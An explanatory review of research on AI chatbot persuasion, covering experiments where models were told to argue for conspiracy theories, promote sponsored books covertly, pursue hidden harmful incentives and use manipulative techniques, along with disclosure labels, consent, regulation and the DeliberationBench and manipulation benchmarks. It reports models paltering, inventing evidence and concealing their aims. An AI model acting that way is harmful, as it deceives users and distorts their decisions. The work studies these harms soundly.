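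| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to argue only with accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction about accuracy, the chatbot promoted theories about as well as it refuted them, though the truth had some advantage in producing large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants in the first two experiments rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative. But an analysis of all four experiments together found higher ratings for the chatbots that argued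 against the theory, so it is unclear which people generally prefer.

When instructed to be accurate, the chatbot did not really argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and it often ended up arguing against it once it began listing facts. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues describe the remaining persuasion as *paltering*, or using true statements to mislead. The chatbot could stress a suggestive fact, leave out its context or put two facts side by side to imply a connection. About 6% of its claims were false, so true claims alone did not produce the whole effect. But even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief rose by 5 points with the instruction and by about 11 points without it.

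These results seem to conflict with the finding that fabrication did not make chatbots more persuasive, but the subject matter may explain the difference. A model arguing for a tax policy can cite plenty of true facts, so fabrication adds little. Few true facts support the claim that aircraft spread mind-controlling chemicals, so a rule against falsehood removes most of what a model could say for it.

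A fourth experiment compared newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when arguing for a theory. Their share of false claims ranged from 41% for Claude to 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points, so developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions.

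Corrections helped too. Participants in the first experiment who had heard the case for their theory were told that the chatbot had misled them, then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell to 6 points below where it had started. But they heard the correction immediately, which seldom happens outside an experiment. And when a chatbot has misled someone by paltering, there are no false claims to rebut, so a correction has to supply the missing context.

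*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theories about events that are still developing. Calibration matters more for these theories because investigators may not yet know what happened, so a chatbot that confidently rules out a plot may be claiming more than anyone can establish.

### What the transcripts add

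In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) re-examined the conversations from the 2024 experiments. They object that surveys taken before and after the conversations measure whether attitudes changed, but not how. A participant may have weighed the evidence, or may have deferred to a machine they imagined drew on all available knowledge.

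Wardle and colleagues also doubt that facts alone changed people's minds. The researchers had instructed the model to help people reflect on their own reasoning, and it often used techniques from a style of counselling called motivational interviewing, such as asking open questions, offering affirmation, and repeating or summarising what the person had said. Some participants resisted, and a few were angry. One told the chatbot that it took anything it read as the truth. Wardle and colleagues suggest that such conversations may have strengthened some people's belief, although a few hostile remarks are too little evidence to tell.

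Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that each conversation mixed argument with social cues. They thought evidence caused most of the change, since the chatbot mainly offered facts and alternative explanations and the effect lasted for two months. Their later results give the critics some support. In the 2026 experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, as expected if they were partly deferring to it. Trust could also make people read the arguments more carefully, so this is not conclusive. But if deference explains much of the change, these participants were lucky that the chatbot was accurate, because they would have followed it just as readily in the other direction.

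### Whether people end up better informed

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that has not been instructed to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 British general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*).

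They then asked 1,147 people how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants researched two of these topics, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. On the topics they researched, they came to believe true statements more and false ones less, and the improvement was almost identical with both tools. In the statistical model, research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, and search engine users about 20.

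Researching the topics also moved people somewhat towards progressive positions, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This suggests that the shift came from looking into the topics, unless chatbots and search results share the same slant. Had researchers surveyed only chatbot users, they might have attributed the shift to the chatbot.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version affected users' knowledge differently from ordinary GPT-4o. But the instructions pushed different users in opposite directions, so their effects could have cancelled out in the average. The researchers note that they studied four issues in one country, and that their chatbots could not search the web, as many now can.

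American studies have found similar results. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found in two national samples that people learned about as much about crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT as from Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters either the usual digital voter guide to the 2024 ballot measures or BallotBot, a chatbot that drew on the official guide. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. That is encouraging for calibration, though BallotBot did not have to select its evidence from everything written about the measures.

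A knowledge test can miss the harm done by presenting only selected facts. The user of the one-sided chatbot could correctly answer questions about all five facts they heard and would score better than before the conversation, but they would also be 97% sure of something that the full evidence leaves at 50%. To detect this, researchers would have to ask about the facts the chatbot omitted, or ask how sure users are of the overall conclusion and compare that with what all the evidence supports.

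### Whether true and relevant information is enough

On one view, persuasion is legitimate as long as everything the persuader says is true and relevant, because such influence looks like rational persuasion. Hewitt and colleagues likewise suggest that a change of mind may be beneficial if it comes from learning the details of a complex policy. The rule is also fairly easy to enforce, because a fact-checker can apply it claim by claim. An instruction to be accurate also cut the effect of promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds.

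One objection is that true and relevant facts, depending on which are selected, can leave the same user 97% or 3% confident in a claim. If the persuader would have found five true facts for either side, a user who hears five learns which side the persuader chose but very little about the question. A defender could point out that lawyers argue this way without being accused of manipulating the jury, but jurors know what a lawyer's job is and hear the facts for the other side from a second lawyer. Someone who asks a single chatbot about a referendum has no opposing advocate to supply those facts.

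A speaker can select evidence fairly without mentioning all of it. This is the reply to defenders' further claim that a rule against omission would condemn all speech, since nobody can mention everything. One can compare what a user should believe after hearing the chosen evidence with what they should believe after hearing all of it. The two differ by 47 percentage points in the one-sided conversation and by about one in the example of the false conspiracy theory. A chatbot that gave only two of the ten pieces of evidence about turnout, one on each side, would leave the user at 50%, as all ten would.

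How much accuracy protects users also depends on the topic. It protects them well against a plain falsehood, which few true facts support, but little on a disputed policy, including most referendum questions, where plenty of true facts support each side. The objection therefore succeeds on the topics where it matters most for political conversations. Accuracy is necessary, but a chatbot can be completely accurate and still decide the user's conclusion for them.

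Comparing beliefs in this way requires somebody to judge how strong each piece of evidence is, and experts may disagree. It also works only for factual claims, such as whether turnout would rise, and not for how much a drawback should matter to the user. For drawbacks, one can ask whether the user would have wanted to know about them before deciding. A user who wants every ballot to count in the final round would want to know that some drop out before then.

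## Hidden aims, consent and the rules on them

The user's change of mind may be illegitimate even if the sponsored chatbot gives the same accurate replies as the balanced one. Whether it is depends on how much the user relied on the chatbot's judgement rather than on arguments they could assess themselves.

Suppose both chatbots say that the drawbacks of ranked-choice voting are minor. A neutral chatbot might say this in 80% of cases where the drawbacks are minor and 20% of cases where they are not (these figures are invented). Its remark would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a user who began at even odds should become 80% sure that the drawbacks are minor. A chatbot working for the yes campaign would say the same thing in either case, so its remark has a ratio of 1 and should leave the user at 50%. But the user thinks this chatbot is neutral and becomes 80% sure anyway, which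 is more confident than the remark justifies, even if it is true.

Nobody checks everything, and knowing who the client is helps people decide what to check. But an argument the user can check on the spot, such as why ranking candidates makes it safer to back a minor one, is no worse for coming from a campaign.

### Sponsored recommendations from a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested hidden sponsorship in two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked one by chance. They then promoted the sponsored books in five ways.

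| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

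A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its aim.

Instructing the chatbot to persuade changed people's choices. Merely showing sponsored books first had little effect in either format, so talking to a chatbot was not enough by itself. The models seldom invented facts about the books. They praised the sponsored ones and matched them to the reader's tastes, and they attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The caveats and flat descriptions predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than any form of praise did. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a fact-checker would have missed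 much of the influence.

In a study by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that labels are useless, because the researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points and recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues infer that persuasion produced genuine conviction. That conviction cannot have been very strong, because most people gave up a book worth several dollars for one dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked with a persuading chatbot, or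 roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

Choosing a novel matters less than voting, and people have less reason to resist a suggestion about which novel to choose. But a real advertiser would match products to each customer, which might work better than random assignment did.

### Hidden incentives in personal advice

Advice about money, health or relationships is a more serious case, because people may act on it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports an experiment in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each discussed a practical question of their choice with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful incentive, such as making the user depend on it, spend money or reveal private details. In others it had a hidden prosocial incentive, such as encouraging the user to seek support from other people. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement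 from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Harmful incentives moved beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction. Prosocial incentives moved them by −2.8 points when the chatbot gave generic advice and −0.4 when it tailored its advice to the person. Neither change was clearly different from zero. Tailoring made no significant difference to the effect of harmful incentives either. The paper suggests that people already agreed with many of the prosocial statements and could not agree much more, so the result does not show that models are better at harmful influence than helpful influence.

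Both kinds of incentive were hidden, and the users had agreed to neither. Both violate a procedural standard, although a survey of opinion change would have detected only the harmful kind.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tests an interface meant to expose such incentives during the conversation. It flags replies that contain a manipulative tactic, highlights the wording and explains which hidden incentive it may serve. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot with a harmful aim for advice, and those who saw the flags shifted 78% less towards that aim. But every chatbot was manipulative, so a tool that made people distrust all advice would have produced the same result. To rule this out, researchers would have to show similar flags beside honest advice.

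### Telling people it is an AI, and telling them what it wants

The most common proposal is to label messages written by AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI, told others that it was a human expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), even though nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

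Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared this kind of label with a disclosure of intent. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups. Each participant talked to the same chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

| What participants saw | Average shift (points out of 100) |
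|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A card and a banner saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's instructions: its position, its method and the order to conceal its goal | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing from the AI label, since 98–99% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot. The disclosure of intent gave them new information and halved the effect. It also led them to think worse of the campaign's methods and support stronger penalties for it.

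All three groups had read that the chatbot was contacting them for a campaign promoting the policy. People who knew this still moved by about 13 points, so naming the client may not be enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot say which part of the longer disclosure worked. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal may have put people off more than learning the goal itself. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change to avoid looking easily fooled.

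Specific disclosures seem to work better than general ones. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" made people trust it slightly less. But the warning barely changed how sure they were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. The study could not rule out a small benefit.

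Users can't tell from such a banner whether the reply in front of them is flattery. Similarly, a "Sponsored" label identifies the promoted book but doesn't show that the chatbot is disparaging the others. By contrast, the instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people identified which position to expect arguments for, and Smith and colleagues' interface flagged particular sentences. But the studies also measured different things, and people may find it harder to give up a good opinion of themselves than a new opinion about a policy.

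### When good reasons are not enough

A persuader who is open about their aim may still be wrong to persuade. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (2024), Mitchell and Douglas argue that an influence can meet all four conditions of their definition of rational persuasion and still be *pro tanto* wrong. They list five ways an influence can be wrong: it can interfere with autonomy, induce a mistake, treat the person as less than an equal, cause harm, or come from someone without the standing to exert it. Any of these can happen even when the persuader gives only true reasons.

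Mitchell and Douglas give a simple example of selective truth. Daphne wants Charles to think that a closed shop is open, so she tells him only true things that suggest it is, such as its usual hours. In a case they take from Claudia Mills, a politician talks about jobs in one neighbourhood and gay rights in another, and leaves out whatever would lose votes in each. Mills thinks this is acceptable because no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician chooses topics by their effect on the vote, not by what the audience cares about.

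Mitchell and Douglas's cases about standing don't involve misleading anyone. In one, Bertha is pregnant and undecided about an abortion, and Alice, an acquaintance, gives her good arguments for one choice without being asked. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering reasons can be paternalistic if it arises from distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust and intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make. Mitchell and Douglas describe his concern that advice given too early can stop someone from engaging with the reasons for themselves. They add that advice given after Bertha has decided may be even more disrespectful, because it implies that she chose badly.

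Philosophers disagree about what makes such persuasion wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, holds that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will, so it matters a great deal whether the person asked for the arguments. Another reply, *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, attributes the wrong to the setting. For example, two camps may both have scientific arguments about diet that a layperson cannot weigh, so whichever camp reaches the person first persuades them.

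Someone who asks a chatbot about ranked-choice voting has invited an answer, so the chatbot has better standing to address them than a campaign that texts strangers. But the invitation covers only what the user asked. If a user asks how officials count the ballots, a chatbot that explains the count and then argues for a yes vote goes beyond the invitation, however good its arguments are.

### Whether influence must be easy to resist

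Many philosophers hold that there is a reason against using any influence that people cannot easily resist. This looks like a useful test for hidden aims, since it is hard to resist what one does not know about. In Yashar Saghai's account of easy resistibility, the best known, people can easily resist an influence if they can notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers, both without much effort.

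De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people can resist a nudge without noticing it. In their example, a company secretly places expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level so that its staff will buy them. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for something healthier and takes that instead. He resists the nudge easily without knowing that anyone is trying to influence him.

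In the same way, a voter who has long wanted a quick, simple count could remain unpersuaded by the sponsored chatbot without suspecting it had a sponsor. This limits the test, because the chatbot would still have deceived that voter about whom it served. A user with no settled view lacks this protection and depends much more on knowing the aim.

Good arguments cause a different problem for the test. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and ‘Easy Resistibility’* (2025) points out that if "easy to resist" means "resistible without much effort", typical rational persuasion fails the test. Someone who follows a sound argument from premises they accept may find it very hard to keep rejecting the conclusion, and few people would want that to be easy. A defender of the test could require only that people can resist an influence by finding fault with the reasons. That would permit strong arguments, but it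 would again raise the question of what the speaker left out, so resistibility cannot replace the other standards.

### What consent to persuasion would take

If the wrong lies in going against people's wills, their consent could remove it. Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that people keep many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group. A persuader who ignores these reasons is insensitive, one who points them out is uncivil, and one who uses them without saying so is manipulative. Marshall thinks fully informed, rational consent can remove the disrespect entirely, and might even permit underhand rhetorical tricks if the person has agreed to persuasion by any means. A good cause, by contrast, may justify a trick, but the persuader still owes an apology.

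People need to know certain things for their consent to be informed. De Marco and Douglas distinguish three kinds of fact about a nudge, and these carry over to chatbots:

- *what is there*: the replies contain certain arguments and omit others
- *what it does*: such a selection tends to move people towards yes
- *who arranged it, and why*: a committee chose it in order to win votes.

The sponsored chatbot's user knows part of the first fact and none of the third. Facts can also be general or specific. A line in the terms of service saying that some answers may be sponsored is general, and the user could agree to it and forget it. To consent to this conversation, they would need to know specifically that this chatbot is set up to promote a yes vote.

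Users also have to consent before the influence begins, and they need a real alternative. If the only chatbot that explains the referendum is the committee's, agreeing to use it is weak evidence of consent. Users should be able to get a neutral explanation instead and to withdraw consent halfway through. People do not necessarily leave when they learn the aim. After the two compulsory exchanges in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had seen the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen nothing (3.4 against 3.0). But they were taking part in a study, and voters at home might close the window.

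A user can meet these conditions in one sentence, such as "Give me the strongest case for voting yes." This makes a one-sided answer legitimate, because the user knows which side they will hear and can ask for the other. The user has not agreed to be given invented studies, however. One user's consent also doesn't resolve other voters' objection that a campaign is deceiving people on a large scale.

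### What current rules demand

**The EU AI Act.** Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all of these further conditions hold:

- the technique aims at, or has the effect of, materially distorting people's behaviour
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
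- the decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban in Article 5 therefore depends on both process and outcome, and it probably would not cover the sponsored conversation. A chatbot that poses as neutral arguably deceives people, but the Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly in terms of health and financial interests, and a changed vote on electoral reform does not obviously affect either. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 describe lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives. The sponsored chatbot does not fit that description, but the ban still would not apply without significant harm.

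Other provisions fit the case better. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote in a referendum. Once the rules for such systems apply, the provider would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These requirements concern process, but they deal more with safe design than with telling voters who the client is. Article 50, applicable since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. That disclosure made no measurable difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr prefer the approach of the EU's regulation on political advertising, which makes advertisers name their sponsors, but they note that the regulation does not govern chatbots.

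**The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice** is a voluntary European code from July 2025. Signatories with the most capable models agree to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers. The definition gives particular weight to long conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence. Although this concerns the process of influence, developers have to assess the risk of large-scale harm. The Code would therefore apply to a model that made millions of sponsored conversations cheap and effective, but not to a single such conversation.

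**The US executive order** *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, covers only language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". This restriction is mostly about process, and its exception works as a disclosure rule. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so it condemns some conclusions in advance. The order would not apply to the committee's chatbot. If an agency bought a chatbot with the same hidden instructions, those instructions would conflict with the order, unless perhaps users could easily read them.

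OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including by selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. This rule covers how a model influences users, but the committee's agenda is not the model's own, and the Spec lets businesses direct the model to argue for a position. The Spec's default rule against misleading users, including by withholding important information, is more relevant, though businesses can relax parts of it. OpenAI also commits in the Spec to not allowing manipulation at scale, and its separate usage policies of October 2025 prohibited all political campaigning.

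The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. A business may give Claude a persona or limit its topics, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. The committee could probably have Claude argue openly for a yes vote, but instructing it to pose as a neutral assistant would conflict with the constitution.

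Written rules do not guarantee that a model will follow them. Salvi and colleagues had five models promote books to users, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly before publishing this constitution. They found no significant differences between the models in how often users chose a sponsored book, even when the models were told to hide the persuasion.

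## Measuring whether AI influence is legitimate

Checking whether models follow rules against manipulation requires testing how they influence people. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome, and a conversation can involve one without the other. For example, someone may give a parent sound reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients, so a fair process leads to a bad outcome. A procedural standard concerns the process, which surveys before and after a conversation do not capture.

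Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx compare the opinion changes that chatbots produce with those from deliberative polls, which they consider a legitimate way of changing minds. A team at Google DeepMind counts manipulative techniques in a chatbot's replies and separately measures whether people change their minds.

### How DeliberationBench works

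Kroner Dale and colleagues start from the claim that an AI system should influence users much as a deliberative poll on the same topic would have done. DeliberationBench tests this in five steps:

1. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. Of these, 29 concern US policy and 36 concern how chatbots should behave. Three are about ranked-choice voting, in local, state and congressional elections.
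2. For each proposal, they calculated how far the poll participants' average support had moved on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. They recruited 4,088 Americans online, assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models at random, and asked for their opinions on the proposals in that topic.
4. About three-quarters of these people discussed their topic with the chatbot. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel.
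5. Everyone rated the proposals again, and the researchers compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the poll.

The travel conversations mattered because half of the topics were about chatbots, and simply using one might change people's opinions of them. In the other conversations, the researchers interfered as little as possible. The only standing instruction they gave the models was not to reveal the model's name or company. Participants could edit a prepared opening message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. They wrote an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes.

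### What the comparison found

Opinions tended to shift in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as they had in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues found a significant association for both the US policy proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). Here, p is the probability that an association at least this strong would arise by chance if no real association existed. The association also held among supporters of each party and among people with different initial attitudes.

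There was no evidence of an association in the control group for either set of proposals (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This suggests that discussing the topic shifted people's opinions. But the control group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be stronger evidence.

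The polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points (p = 0.02), while the gap rose by a non-significant 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations (p = 0.71). Two processes can move average opinion equally but affect the gap differently. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a proposal, with averages of 8 and 4. If a poll leaves the Democrats at 8 and moves the Republicans to 5, the overall average rises from 6 to 6.5 and the gap narrows from 4 to 3. If chatbots raise both parties by half a point, the overall average also reaches 6.5, but the gap is still 4.

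The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on US policy and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. That rise was significant (p < 0.01), but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so part of it may come from answering the same survey twice. The results show that the chatbots did not reduce disagreement, but it is unclear whether they increased it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause but did not test this.

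The six models had very similar effects on opinion. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets (p = 0.01), and that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Users nevertheless rated the models quite differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 significantly lower ratings than the other models on most measures. How much users like a chatbot therefore seems only weakly related to how it influences them. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed moderate differences in influence.

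### How noise weakens an association

Each average shift is an estimate from a limited number of people and includes some chance error. This makes the association between polls and chatbots look weaker than it is. Statisticians use *reliability* to mean the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences and not chance. If ρ is the correlation between the true shifts, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about

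r = ρ × √(reliability of the poll shifts × reliability of the chatbot shifts).

If the true correlation were 0.8 and the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.44, just over half the true value.

Reliabilities this low can easily arise. About 256 people discussed each proposal with a chatbot. If individual opinion changes had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average shift on a proposal would have a standard error of 2/√256 = 0.125 points. If the true shifts on different proposals also had a standard deviation of 0.125 points, chance and real differences would contribute equally to the variation in measured shifts, so the reliability would be 0.5. Both standard deviations are invented but plausible for shifts as small as those in the study.

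Hewitt and colleagues are therefore right that their estimates probably understate the association, but it could still be anywhere from fairly weak to strong. An observed correlation of 0.44 across the 29 US policy proposals would have a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.69. Correcting for the reliabilities above would change that interval to between about 0.16 and the maximum of 1. The real uncertainty is greater still, because the same people rated several proposals, so the proposals are not independent.

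A correlation is also unaffected by any difference that applies equally to every proposal. If chatbots raised support for every proposal by half a point more than the polls did, r would stay the same.

### From similar results to a legitimate process

Hewitt and colleagues offer DeliberationBench as a procedural standard, but it compares outcomes. Inferring a legitimate process from similar outcomes requires assuming that polls change opinions mainly through good influences, such as information and discussion, and that chatbots with similar results probably work through similar influences.

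Kroner Dale and colleagues state the assumption about polls openly, and there is some evidence for it. According to Goyal and colleagues, Neblo (2007) argued that the case for deliberative reforms depends on whether opinions change through mechanisms such as reason-giving and reciprocity. In five small-group deliberations, he found that influence ran through networks of respect rather than friendship or familiarity. However, the experts who prepare a poll's briefing may share a slant with the texts that models learn from. If so, the chatbots would match the polls partly for that reason.

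The assumption about chatbots is weaker. In all five ranked-choice conversations, the user moved from 5 to 7. If participants in the 2022 poll had also become more favourable to the reform, all five conversations would match the poll equally well, including the one with the invented study. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that models could move people in the "right" direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They therefore recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether models give people true beliefs and represent diverse viewpoints.

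Similar results are still some evidence of a fair process. A chatbot working for a client would push users towards the client's positions, and across dozens of proposals the resulting opinion changes would probably match the polls less often than those from ordinary conversations do. The benchmark should therefore be fairly good at detecting a broad political agenda, but poor at detecting bad arguments for conclusions that deliberation also favours. Hewitt and colleagues tested only ordinary models. Adding chatbots with known faults, such as one that flatters users and one that invents evidence, would show which faults the benchmark can detect.

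Polls also go out of date. The proposals on taxes and benefits come from 2019, and the researchers left out immigration and other issues on which the relevant information had changed too much. They expect many of the remaining questions, especially those about AI, to need new polls soon. Even a recent poll is useful only if people in a different random sample would have changed their minds in much the same way, which Kroner Dale and colleagues say they have to assume.

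A chatbot may get a worse score for influencing people better than a poll would. Suppose researchers discover after the 2022 poll that far more ballots drop out of the count than its briefing said. A chatbot that tells users this may lower support for the reform, whereas the poll raised it. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people should investigate each large divergence separately and be most suspicious of those that benefit the company behind the model. This is sensible, but the investigators can't use the poll to decide which influence was better. They will have to examine the facts and arguments, which the comparison with polls was meant to avoid.

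Hewitt and colleagues also say that developers should not train models to match the polls. Doing so would reward the model for moving users in a particular direction on each proposal, by whatever arguments worked. Developers would then be using a standard meant for judging the process to decide which conclusions users should reach. Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a correlation of zero, and especially a negative one, as a cause for concern, but they do not regard a correlation of 1 as ideal.

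The benchmark avoids much of the criticism when it is used as a warning in this way, but the absence of a warning is then only modestly reassuring. Hewitt and colleagues claim more than that when they write that their results suggest "broadly epistemically desirable effects", but they did not measure whether the conversations improved users' knowledge or reasoning.

### Counting manipulative techniques

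Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured process and outcome separately. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion or preference, learned more about the topic under one of three conditions, and answered again:

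- *Explicit steering*: the model had a covert goal, such as turning the user against police use of live facial recognition, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- *Non-explicit steering*: the model had the covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- *Cards*: participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to an AI.

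The researchers use *propensity* to mean how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and *efficacy* to mean how well it succeeds in changing beliefs or behaviour. They list eight techniques: appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making people doubt their own perception, making false promises, pressuring people to conform, and creating false urgency or scarcity.

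To measure efficacy, the researchers recorded whether people who initially disagreed with the model's goal crossed the midpoint of the scale to the goal's side. People who already agreed or were neutral counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance towards the goal. The researchers also gave participants a chance to act. In the policy experiments, for example, people could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. In finance, they could stake extra money on their chosen split between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they could pay for a trial of a food supplement. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

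| Domain and outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
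| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, the model was significantly more effective than the cards under both kinds of steering, except at raising donations. In finance, it was significantly more effective on all three outcomes in the table. In health, its only significant advantage was in making people change sides under explicit steering. Under non-explicit steering, it strengthened health preferences significantly less often than the cards did.

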